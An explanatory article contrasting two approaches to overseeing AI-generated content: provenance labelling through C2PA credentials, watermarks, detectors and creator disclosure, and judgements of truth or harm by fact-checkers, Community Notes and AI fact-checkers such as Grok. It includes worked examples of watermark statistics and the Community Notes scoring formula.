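# Labelling how content was made or judging whether it is true: two approaches to overseeing AI

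## What is the difference between labelling how content was made and judging whether it is true?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video, much of which looks or sounds like something a person wrote or a camera recorded. Governments, social media platforms and newsrooms have responded with two kinds of oversight. The first is to establish how content was made and tell viewers, usually with a short label such as "AI-generated". The second is to judge whether content is true or likely to do harm, and to act on that judgment.

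The *provenance* of content is the record of how it came to be, covering the tool that made it, the edits that followed and sometimes the source. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for attaching this record to a media file. In its guiding principles, C2PA defines provenance as whatever the producers and custodians of content wish to disclose, in verifiable form, about its creation and later changes, so the record is only as full as they choose to make it. A *provenance label* is the notice that viewers see.

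A *truth judgement* is a finding by a person, institution or program that a claim is true, false or misleading. A *harm judgement* is a finding that content is likely to cause harm, whether or not it is false. For example, posting a stranger's real home address to invite harassment does harm with true information. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) calls such material malinformation, and distinguishes it from misinformation (false, but shared without malice) and disinformation (false and meant to deceive). A false claim may also do little harm. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), a language model rated misleading posts separately for AI origin, believability and harmfulness. It rated one AI-made post about entertainment as highly believable and low in harm, and a post made without AI as hard to believe and medium in harm.

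In national law, truth judgements are much the commoner tool. Abbas and colleagues coded 409 laws, policies and drafts on online information from 1995 to 2025. About a quarter of the binding ones empower a designated body to decide whether a claim is true. About 4% regulate provenance, and legislatures adopted nearly all of those after 2023. (The categories overlap, so one law can count under both.)

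### Origin and truth vary independently

In *AI Governance Roundtable #4*, a record of a discussion among industry, government and academics in Singapore, Koh and Chen state that provenance and truthfulness have no inherent connection. There are four possible combinations, since content made by a person or by AI can be either true or false.

| | AI made it | A camera recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | An AI illustration of a true fact. AI label: yes. Finding of falsity: no. | A genuine photograph with an accurate caption. AI label: no. Finding of falsity: no. |
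| **False or misleading** | An AI image of an event that never happened. AI label: yes. Finding of falsity: yes. | A genuine old photograph presented as today's news. AI label: no. Finding of falsity: yes. |

A rule that requires labels on AI content applies whether the content is accurate or false, while a rule against falsehood applies whatever tool produced the content. The two rules overlap only on false AI content, such as an AI image of an event that never happened. Such an image is also the usual example in arguments about deepfakes (realistic media made or altered with AI that would falsely appear authentic).

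One example of that overlap is a picture from October 2026 that appeared to show the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in front of a whiteboard plan involving "SPAIN". Ed Payne rejected it in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) because an online tool attributed it to OpenAI's software and no established news outlet had reported anything that matched. The tool's result concerned the picture's origin. Payne also needed the news search to check the event, because an AI picture can illustrate something that did happen.

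*Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) deals mostly with accurate AI content. Its examples include a video that animates medical data for teaching and synthetic images that simplify complex data in infographics. Under a general labelling rule, these would carry the same notice as the Netanyahu picture. Germani and Spitale argue that the notice would stigmatise legitimate work and encourage misplaced trust in unlabelled content.

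The old photograph raises the opposite problem, because a rule about AI doesn't cover it. *Image, Tell me your story!* (2024) found that images out of context, like this one, were consistently the most common kind of visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact-checked claims, recorded an abrupt rise in AI images during 2023, but when its data ended that year, altered or fabricated content was still no more common than genuine content in a false context. In December 2025, 252 of 1,605 fact-checking articles counted by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a fact-checking and research network, dealt with AI-made or AI-altered content, which EDMO (2026) reported as a record. After a drop in May, EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) counted 210 out of 1,361, or 15%. A rule confined to AI content would therefore have missed roughly 85% of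 what these fact-checkers examined. But fact-checkers choose what to check, so the share may be different across everything people see. They also have little reason to write about accurate AI content, so the counts don't show how much of it there is.

A fuller provenance record could help a viewer more with the old photograph than an AI label can. If the camera had signed the file with a date, a viewer could compare that date with the caption and notice the mismatch. The viewer would still have to judge whether the caption is true. This works only for pictures that were given such a record and still have it.

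Both axes of the grid also simplify real cases. Koh and Chen describe AI involvement as a spectrum from fully generated images to unedited photographs, with cases such as a video call with a virtual background in between. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deal with this by defining "synthetic" relative to a question. They count an item as synthetic only if a generative step materially changed the property being examined. On that definition, a portrait with an AI-made background is synthetic if the question is where the person stood, but not if the question is who the person is.

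Sometimes it is not known whether a claim is true. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, a picture spread of an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly robbed of their clothes. *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) classified the picture as synthetic, relying on AI detection tools, which estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. Sarah Thompson's *Fact Check* for Lead Stories (2026) reached the same conclusion but described the robbery itself as unconfirmed. A provenance label would have been correct from the first hour, but it would not have settled whether anyone robbed an elderly couple.

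### The 2023 MIT framework

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known statement of the distinction. It argues that anyone who designs a labelling programme must first decide what it is for, and it offers two goals. A *process-based* goal is to tell viewers how someone created or edited the content, without taking a position on its consequences. An *impact-based* goal is to reduce the chance that content misleads people, whether or not AI helped make it.

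Wittenberg and colleagues' own version of the grid adds some awkward cases. If an algorithm removes strangers from the background of a family photo, the image is AI-edited but not misleading. A video that someone has spliced by hand to present real footage out of context is misleading, even though no AI was used. They note that such "cheapfakes" may be just as damaging as wholly synthetic media.

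The choice of goal affects how a label should be worded and how platforms should treat the labelled content. A process label needs neutral wording because much of the content under it is harmless, while an impact label can be negative because it is meant to lower belief in the content. Wittenberg and colleagues also think that a process label should probably not change how a platform's algorithm ranks a post, but that AI content labelled "false" or "misleading" should perhaps reach fewer people.

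They give three reasons to choose the process goal, even though worry about deception is what usually prompts calls for labels. Being open about provenance may be valuable in itself. Platforms may find it easier, and less contentious, to estimate how content was made than whether it is true. And people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a label that seems neutral. The last two reasons are predictions about platforms and readers that evidence could overturn.

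The later paper *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) renames the impact-based approach "harm-based" and tests *hybrid labels*, which combine a notice of AI origin with a warning that the content may mislead. The new name can confuse, because the harm-based label warned that an image "could mislead people". That is closer to a judgement about truth than to a finding that true information, such as someone's home address, puts a person in danger. In the experiments, readers also treated a notice of AI origin as a reason to doubt the claim, which complicates the idea that such a label is neutral.

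### How it was made, who made it and whether it is correct

People discussing "authentic" content often conflate three facts that need separate evidence. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, gives the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator can establish that the photograph is real without establishing that the remnant came from an Iranian missile, or that the missile fell there on the day in question. Reporters at The New York Times consulted experts to settle the missile's origin, and would have needed to even with a perfect record from the camera.

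Who made a piece of content is a separate question from how it was made. C2PA's principles forbid its specifications to require the identity of whoever makes a statement about a file, partly because the intended users include journalists and human-rights defenders in dangerous places. A file can therefore carry a valid account of how it was made without naming anyone. A separate specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation sign the content, which generally indicates that they authorised it or took an active part in it. Knowing who signed does not directly show whether the content is correct, since a reputable newspaper can sign a photograph with a mistaken caption and an anonymous witness can post one with an accurate caption. Jia and colleagues also treat as separate the question of whether the people in a picture agreed to its use.

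Researchers use similar terms for different things. Schellmann and colleagues use "authentication" for confirming that a photograph is a real photograph. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, contrasts provenance, the history of a file, with "authenticity", which it takes to include whether the content truthfully represents real events. An old photograph presented as today's news can therefore be authenticated in the newsroom sense while lacking authenticity in the sense used in the C2PA critique.

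### A finding does not settle the response

A finding is a conclusion that AI made the content, that it is false, or that it will probably hurt someone. A response is what a platform or a state then does, such as labelling the post, ranking it lower in the feed, removing it, or punishing the person who posted it. Any of these findings can lead to any of these responses, although it is natural to pair provenance with labels and falsehood with removal.

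Under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, as Koh and Chen describe it, the government can insert a notice into a post that contains a falsehood, with a link to its own clarification. The post stays up and the notice looks like a label, but it rests on the state's judgement that the post contains a falsehood. Labelling how content was made can lead to measures harsher than a notice. Germani and Spitale point out that platforms could use a durable machine-readable signature to limit the circulation of AI content automatically. China's 2025 labelling measures require service providers to mark AI-made content, and Abbas and colleagues note that sanctions may follow under other laws. A company could in principle be penalised over an unlabelled picture that misled nobody.

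An honest label also does not exempt content from other rules. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, Vimeo and YouTube both prioritize enforcement against AI content that breaks their existing policies, even if the creator has disclosed the use of AI.

Many of the instruments in Abbas and colleagues' dataset allow punishment without designating an entity to determine what is true. Of the 409 instruments, 287 include a power to fine and 242 a power to imprison, but only 104 empower an entity to determine truth or falsity, so at least 183 of the instruments with fines designate no such entity. Courts may still rule on truth under these instruments, because a judge who tries a false-news charge has to decide whether the news was false.

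Jia and colleagues put the separation into notation:

*x* → *S*(*x*, σ) → *E*(*q* | *x*, σ) → *a*

Here *x* is the media item, σ is the setting in which someone checks it (what they can access and whom they trust), *S* is the set of signals they observe, *E* is their assessment of one specific claim *q*, and *a* is the action. Each arrow must be justified separately. The action depends on how uncertain the assessment is and how much harm an error would do, so an AI detector's score may be enough to send a video for closer review but far too weak to support a public accusation.

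### Three tests for comparing the approaches

Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to obtain a wrong finding on purpose. With labels, a propagandist may strip the watermark (a hidden pattern that a matching detector can find) from an AI image so that it passes as a photograph, or forge one onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. Germani and Spitale cite research that demonstrates both attacks. With judgments about truth, people target whoever decides. Schellmann and colleagues warn that trolls can exploit Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections, to "verify" misleading information.

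Keeping up with the volume of content depends on the cost and speed of each finding. Schellmann and colleagues write that faking is cheap and getting cheaper, while verifying is slow and will probably get slower, because the websites, documents and voices on the phone that a reporter once checked against can now be faked too. Software can read a provenance signal quickly, but only if the content carries one. Platforms also use software to look for misinformation, so both approaches can be partly automated.

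The remaining test is whether a regime keeps institutions from ruling on truth. Koh and Chen present this as an attraction of provenance labels, which leave questions of factuality and harm to the user. The concern is as much that institutions could abuse the power to rule on truth as that they could make mistakes. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that, according to Abbas and colleagues, authorised an official unit to identify false or misleading information about the Indian government. A regime can pass this test in one respect and fail it in another. A law may avoid the word "false" but still define its subject by whether content would falsely appear authentic, as the EU's definition of a deepfake does. Even if officials label only origin, readers may take the label as a verdict on whether the content is true.

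## How does a system establish how content was made?

A platform that wants to label a post "AI-generated" needs evidence of where the content came from. The evidence can be a signed record attached to the file, a watermark the generator added to the content, the output of a program that examines only the content, or a statement by the person who posted it. Each depends on the cooperation of different people, and a missing signal means something different in each case.

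### Signed histories

The C2PA standard is called Content Credentials. Its basic unit is the *manifest*, a package of signed statements about a file. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (version 2.2, May 2025), uses a photograph as its example. Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flood with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes a set of *assertions*, which are statements about the file. They include details of the camera and a thumbnail of the picture.
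2. It computes a *cryptographic hash* of the picture, a short string that comes out differently if anything in the data changes, and stores the hash among the assertions. This ties the manifest to one particular file.
3. It lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.
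4. It embeds the whole package in the image file.

The photojournalist then crops the picture in an editing program that also supports the standard. The program keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, which records the crop and contains a hash of the cropped picture. If the photojournalist combines several pictures, each becomes an "ingredient" with its own history, and the record branches like a family tree.

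An AI generator uses the same format. C2PA's guidance for implementers requires every standard manifest to state whether the file is a new creation or an existing one opened for editing. For a new picture from an AI system, a field called digitalSourceType identifies the source as AI. A platform can read that field and display an AI label without examining the picture. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials*, from IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for the news industry, also states that software that reads these records runs no AI check on the content.

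When a reader opens the published flood picture in a program that supports Content Credentials, the program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest. It also verifies the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list that C2PA manages. The program can't check the camera's original manifest as thoroughly, because the file usually no longer contains the uncropped picture needed to recompute the hash. The reader has to rely on the editing program's record that the original passed the check when the journalist opened it.

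A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements, and that neither the statements nor the picture has changed since. It does not prove that the statements are true. If the camera's clock was wrong, the manifest will contain the wrong date, but the signature will still be valid. The specification quotes a C2PA principle that rules out "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'good' or 'bad'". Under this principle, a checker should establish only that the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. The principle is about the provenance data, but C2PA accepts the same limit for the picture itself in its explainer for general readers. So the reader has to rely on who the signer is and how far they trust them.

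The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the flood picture in software that doesn't support the standard, nothing records the crop. If a newspaper later imports the picture into a program that does support it and signs the result, C2PA holds that the newspaper implicitly vouches for the crop too. Some gaps are deliberate. A human-rights organisation may want to delete the name of whoever filmed police violence, and the specification allows this as long as the claim records the redaction.

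This approach needs camera makers, AI companies, the makers of editing software and the platforms that display the result to take part. The Royal Society and the BBC held a workshop on the idea in 2022. *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet*, the Royal Society's summary note, reports that participants pointed out that news outlets often buy pictures from freelancers and eyewitnesses, who may have no manifests to offer. Closing that gap would require every camera and phone in the world to support the standard, or outlets to verify the pictures by hand.

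Missing credentials provide very little information about how a file was made, because adding them is optional and most authentic photographs from older phones have none. C2PA's explainer addresses whether to distrust media without credentials, and its answer begins with "Maybe". A failed check is more informative because it shows that the file changed after someone signed it, although the change may have been as harmless as resizing.

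### Watermarks

Unlike a manifest, which is attached to the content, a watermark is part of it. The statistics are easiest to follow for text, which a language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At most steps, several tokens would be suitable. One of the foundational methods, according to an Adobe article on text watermarking, comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before each token, the software uses the preceding text to split the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The split changes at every step, so the method doesn't consistently favour any word. Readers don't notice the watermark, but a detector that can reproduce the splits can count how many tokens are green.

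Text without the watermark also lands on green some of the time, by chance. The test asks whether the count is too high for chance to explain:

*z* = (*s* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *γ* is the share of them expected on the green list by chance, and *s* is the number found there. The numerator is the excess over the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-list count by chance. So *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the passage's count exceeds the expected one.

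With *γ* = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. If the detector finds 130, *z* = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high in only slightly more than 1 in 100,000 passages. This assumes that each token behaves like an independent coin toss, which is less accurate when phrases repeat. For the same 65% share of green tokens, *z* rises with length, from 3.0 for 100 tokens to 6.0 for 400.

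Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has chosen a different design. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The software replaces the random number that would normally settle the choice of each word with one that depends on a secret key and the few preceding words, and it leaves the odds of each word unchanged. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi could recognise the sequence afterwards. When Google DeepMind tried the method on some of its Gemini chatbot's traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked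 responses.

Either design works only where the model can choose among several good continuations. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one, so the watermark can't be added there. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of it than loose prose does. Because the watermark depends on the model's word choices, it doesn't track authorship in the ordinary sense. If Claude translates a novel that a person wrote, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, but if it only corrects the punctuation in someone's essay, there may be too few changes to detect. Anthropic accepts that a positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and cannot separate text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

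OpenAI has published figures for its text watermark, textGrain. It set the detector so that about 1% of unmarked passages would trigger a false alarm. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at this setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where word choice is less free. A 1% false-alarm rate is fairly lax, which matters when a platform scans millions of posts. In the green-list test, it would correspond to a threshold of about *z* = 2.3, well below the 4.2 in the worked example.

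The best-known watermark for pictures, video and audio is SynthID, a family that also includes SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind designed it to persist through everyday changes such as compression. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

A watermark needs fewer people to cooperate than a signed history does, but the company that runs the generator must both add the watermark and let other people check for it. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would soon offer a detection service for developers. Checks on other media are more open. OpenAI has a page where anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF. On 7 October 2026 Google launched a public SynthID checker, which covers content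 from Google's own AI and from industry partners' tools, according to *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026).

That checker covered four companies at launch. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that a scan that finds no watermark therefore cannot prove that a person made the file. The file may come from a generator that uses another watermark or none, or its watermark may be too faint to detect. OpenAI's own tool likewise draws no conclusion about an image when it finds no signal.

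### Why companies use metadata and watermarks together

Either kind of mark can be lost in ordinary handling or deliberately removed. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for using both. A manifest can hold a detailed history, including who signed it and what they changed, but can become separated from the file. A watermark holds much less information but is more likely to stay with the picture. If only the SynthID watermark survives in an image from ChatGPT, a checker can still link the image to OpenAI but can't recover the list of edits.

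C2PA also has a way to recover the list. A watermark can contain a reference to a manifest stored online, so software can look up the full record if the embedded copy is lost. Software can also find the manifest using a *fingerprint*, which it computes from the content itself without adding anything to the file. C2PA calls credentials with this kind of backup "durable".

There is some independent evidence that the two kinds of mark differ in durability. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted AI-made images and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded copies where they could. The copies had lost most of the original provenance signals but kept those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers look for.

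The same experiment is the best recent evidence of which generators mark their output. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues prompted ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools produced only one of the two, so there were 17 files in total. The researchers inspected each file with a metadata reader, a Content Credentials checker, OpenAI's verification tool and Google's SynthID check.

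| Tool | Content Credentials | SynthID | Other marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Yes | Other metadata, visible watermark |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Other metadata |
| Runway (image only) | Yes | Yes | Other metadata |
| Adobe | Yes | Not found | Other metadata |
| CapCut | Yes | Not found | Other metadata, visible watermark |
| Grok | Yes | Not found | Other metadata |
| Meta AI (image only) | Not found | Not found | Other metadata |
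| Kling AI | Not found | Not found | Other metadata, visible watermark |
| HappyHorse (video only) | Not found | Not found | Other metadata, visible watermark |
| Luma | Not found | Not found | Visible watermark only |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried some machine-readable signal, and the two without one came from Luma. But the sample included only one or two files per tool, and the checks could find only signals that public tools can read, so any private watermark a company uses would not appear in the table.

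Text watermarks are newer. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in 2026 that Google already put SynthID into most of its AI-generated text. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark text worldwide, with older models to follow, and that Claude would attach Content Credentials to supported files such as PNG and JPG images. OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks and let business customers elsewhere switch the watermark on. These announcements came close together because an EU duty to mark AI output took effect in August 2026. Older models had until 2 December to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

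SynthID is also spreading beyond Google. OpenAI added it to audio in July 2026, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. However, the public can't necessarily check a partner's output yet. In October, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* (Romero, 2026) reported that support for Apple's models was still to come.

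### AI detectors

An AI detector can examine unmarked content without help from the generator's developer. Detectors are typically trained on examples of AI-made and other content to tell the two apart. Google sells one alongside its watermark for checking images from its own and other companies' models. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, it looks for pixel-level artefacts, noise patterns and anomalies in an image's frequency spectrum. In text, the clues are habits of style. Anthropic's examples are frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. The newsletter platform Substack has a built-in text detector from the company Pangram.

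A detector's result is weaker evidence than a watermark match. The designer of a watermark sets *γ*, so it is possible to calculate how often unmarked text will pass the *z*-test by chance. No such calculation exists for the stylistic habits a detector looks for, because people have them too. The developer has to measure the error rate on sample texts or pictures, and that rate may not hold for a different kind of writing, a different camera or a newly released generator. A high score means that the content resembles the AI output used to train the detector, so content from a new model with different habits would be expected to score low.

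People who judge by eye face the same difficulty. In two experiments described at the Royal Society's workshop, Andrew Lewis of the University of Oxford showed participants a deepfake of Tom Cruise among genuine videos. Most could not pick it out, even after a warning that one of the videos was altered. Experience does not remove the difficulty. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, three of the researchers, all used to working with AI content, classified social media posts by whether they had been generated or manipulated and whether they met a legal definition of a deepfake. On the 450 posts they coded in pairs, their agreement on the main labels was between 0.59 and 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also concluded that it is increasingly impossible to tell AI generation from other advanced techniques, such as computer graphics, by looking. A detector may do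 better, but a moderator may find little in the picture to check its answer against.

### Disclosure by the creator

The remaining method is to ask the uploader. The person who posts a video often knows exactly which parts AI made, including changes that left no mark and that no detector would notice. A platform can collect this information with a tick-box, without cooperation from AI companies. But the answer is reliable only if the uploader is honest and knows how the content was made, and someone who reposts a clip may have no idea. Uploaders also have a reason not to disclose AI use, because some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that engagement can fall when a post carries an AI label.

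What a missing disclosure means depends on the platform's rules. In August 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues compared the rules on four platforms. YouTube required creators to disclose when they had used AI to generate or meaningfully alter photorealistic content. TikTok's rule covered realistic-looking scenes or people, and creators could use a caption or sticker instead of the official label. Instagram required disclosure for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not for still images, so a creator could post an unlabelled AI photograph there without breaking a disclosure rule. X offered an optional label and prohibited some categories of synthetic media.

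Viewers can't always tell what kind of evidence a label is based on. TikTok and Instagram show whether the creator or the platform applied it, though Instagram puts this in the post's description. X has a separate label for content from its own model, Grok, but its general AI label doesn't show whether the platform detected AI use or the uploader ticked a box.

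## How does an institution judge whether content is true or harmful?

Software can check a watermark or a signed manifest without any information about the events in a picture. Judging whether a claim is true takes evidence from outside the file, such as official records, witnesses or an earlier copy of the same photograph, and someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. Trained staff make this decision at fact-checking organisations, and volunteers make it for Community Notes. X's chatbot, Grok, usually answers questions about a claim within about a minute. Platforms use software and human moderators to enforce their rules against harmful content.

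### Professional fact-checking

A fact-check begins with the choice of a claim. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, says that its team can examine only a tiny fraction of each day's speeches, articles and posts. The claim also has to be checkable. In *8 tips for fact checking from PolitiFact*, Angie Holan, then editor of the American site PolitiFact, starts by asking whether a statement is fact or opinion, which can be a tough call. Checkers also consider how widely a claim has spread and whether they have the evidence and staff to check it, according to research cited by Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*

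Research, writing and review follow. Suppose a politician says that crime has doubled under the new mayor.

1. The checker asks the politician's office for its source. The office points to burglaries, which rose from 500 to 1,000 a year.
2. The checker looks up the police figures for all crime, which rose from 20,000 to 21,000, or 5%.
3. An independent expert advises on whether a change in how police record crime explains any of the rise.
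4. The checker writes an article that links to the figures, and an editor reviews it and helps to settle the rating.

PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". If a politician is wrong about crime overall but right about burglary, one checker might choose "Half True" and another "Mostly False" on the same evidence. Such disagreements are common. Wack and Warren describe a study by Thomas Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

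The method is subject to some outside control. Holan now directs the International Fact-Checking Network, whose Code of Principles covers nonpartisanship, transparency and methodology. Reporters' Lab's *How We Identify Fact-Checkers* says that independent assessors check whether each signatory follows the code. Their approval applies to the organisation and doesn't certify any particular verdict.

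A platform then decides what to do with the rating. Under the programme Meta ran in the United States until 2025, outside fact-checking organisations rated posts on Facebook and Instagram with terms such as "False", "Partly False" and "Missing Context". Meta attached a label that linked to the fact-check, and showed posts rated false to fewer people.

Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be wrong. Wack and Warren analysed 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that only 8% were "true". Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, was an exception at 73.7%. Most organisations seldom publish a confirmation even when they could, so the absence of a fact-check is weak evidence about whether a claim is true.

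### Community Notes

On X, contributors propose short notes on posts, usually with links to sources, and other contributors rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". The algorithm counts these as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply took the average, the larger political camp could get its own notes displayed. Instead, the algorithm tries to predict every rating from this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

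Here *μ* is the overall mean, and the rater intercept, *i*ᵤ, is how generous the rater usually is. The rater factor, *f*ᵤ, and the note factor, *f*ₙ, are their positions on a spectrum of opinion. The product of these factors is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, *i*ₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't account for.

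The algorithm infers the factors from who has agreed with whom in past ratings, without anyone labelling raters by camp. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the rater factor still lines up closely with political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones.

In a simple example, the overall mean is 0.4 and all raters are of average generosity, so *i*ᵤ = 0. Left-camp raters have a factor of −1 and right-camp raters have a factor of +1. Both camps like note A, but only the right camp likes note B.

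| | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Note intercept *i*ₙ | Note factor *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Note A** | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Note B** | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For note B, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 on the right, which matches the ratings. In 2025, X's basic threshold for displaying a note was an intercept of 0.40, so note A passes and note B fails. If 90 people on the right and 10 on the left rated note B, 90% of them would call it helpful, but the same values would still fit every rating, so the intercept would still be 0.1. Note A gets its high intercept only because both camps approve of it.

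The real calculation estimates all the terms together and adds a penalty that pulls them towards zero. *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm, points out that the penalty is uneven, so the model uses ideology to explain as much of the ratings as possible before it raises a note's intercept. Li and Bakker add that the penalty affects notes with few ratings more, because there is less data to push the intercept up. A good note with few ratings can therefore score below a mediocre one with many.

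A note needs more than a high intercept to appear. According to its March 2025 documentation, X waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and up to 180 if a second model predicts that the note will lose its "Helpful" status. A note also faces a higher threshold, or can't appear at all, if an unexpectedly large number of raters mark it "Incorrect". Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), writing from inside X's Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about 10 ratings to appear.

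Contributors can also write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, but X never displays them. Wack and Warren found this rule in the scoring code in August 2026. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok to check, and raters marked these notes "Helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X's documentation says the company plans to allow "not misleading" notes.

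The procedure measures agreement, and both camps could agree on something false. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, in which 97% of the notes were entirely accurate. This result is reassuring for a subject with many authoritative sources, but less so for breaking news. Meta's *Community Notes* (2026) describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and stresses that the community, rather than Meta, decides what to write and rate.

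### AI fact-checkers

Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and receive a public answer. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Where they could recover an answer, the median wait was 59 seconds. Grok rated 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on 2.1%. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so a reader who doubts an answer often has to repeat the research.

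Renault and colleagues found that Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% agreement among the professionals themselves. The result is better than it sounds, since no system could agree fully with people who disagree with each other. But it doesn't show that Grok was right in 57.9% of cases, because there was no settled answer to compare it with. An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, also compared Grok with the chatbot Perplexity. The two gave the same assessment of 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one answered "true" and the other "false".

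In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings each of more than 6,000 claims had received. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages performance across the six ratings, with a maximum of 1. The models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

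The models are more than a year old, so the low scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do in December 2026. The high score shows only that a model can apply a fact-check someone has already done, because the summaries came from the organisation whose ratings the models had to predict. That ability is useful when an old rumour returns, but much less useful for a claim that nobody has investigated yet.

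### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to propose Community Notes, which people still rate. According to Miller and colleagues, X decides whether a program can take part by checking its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for harassment and abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will find that each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion, and enough notes must score well. None of these checks directly tests whether a note is correct.

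After admission, a program's daily allowance depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

A rate of 10% allows a program 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. This rewards programs for writing notes that raters approve of, which should usually favour accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

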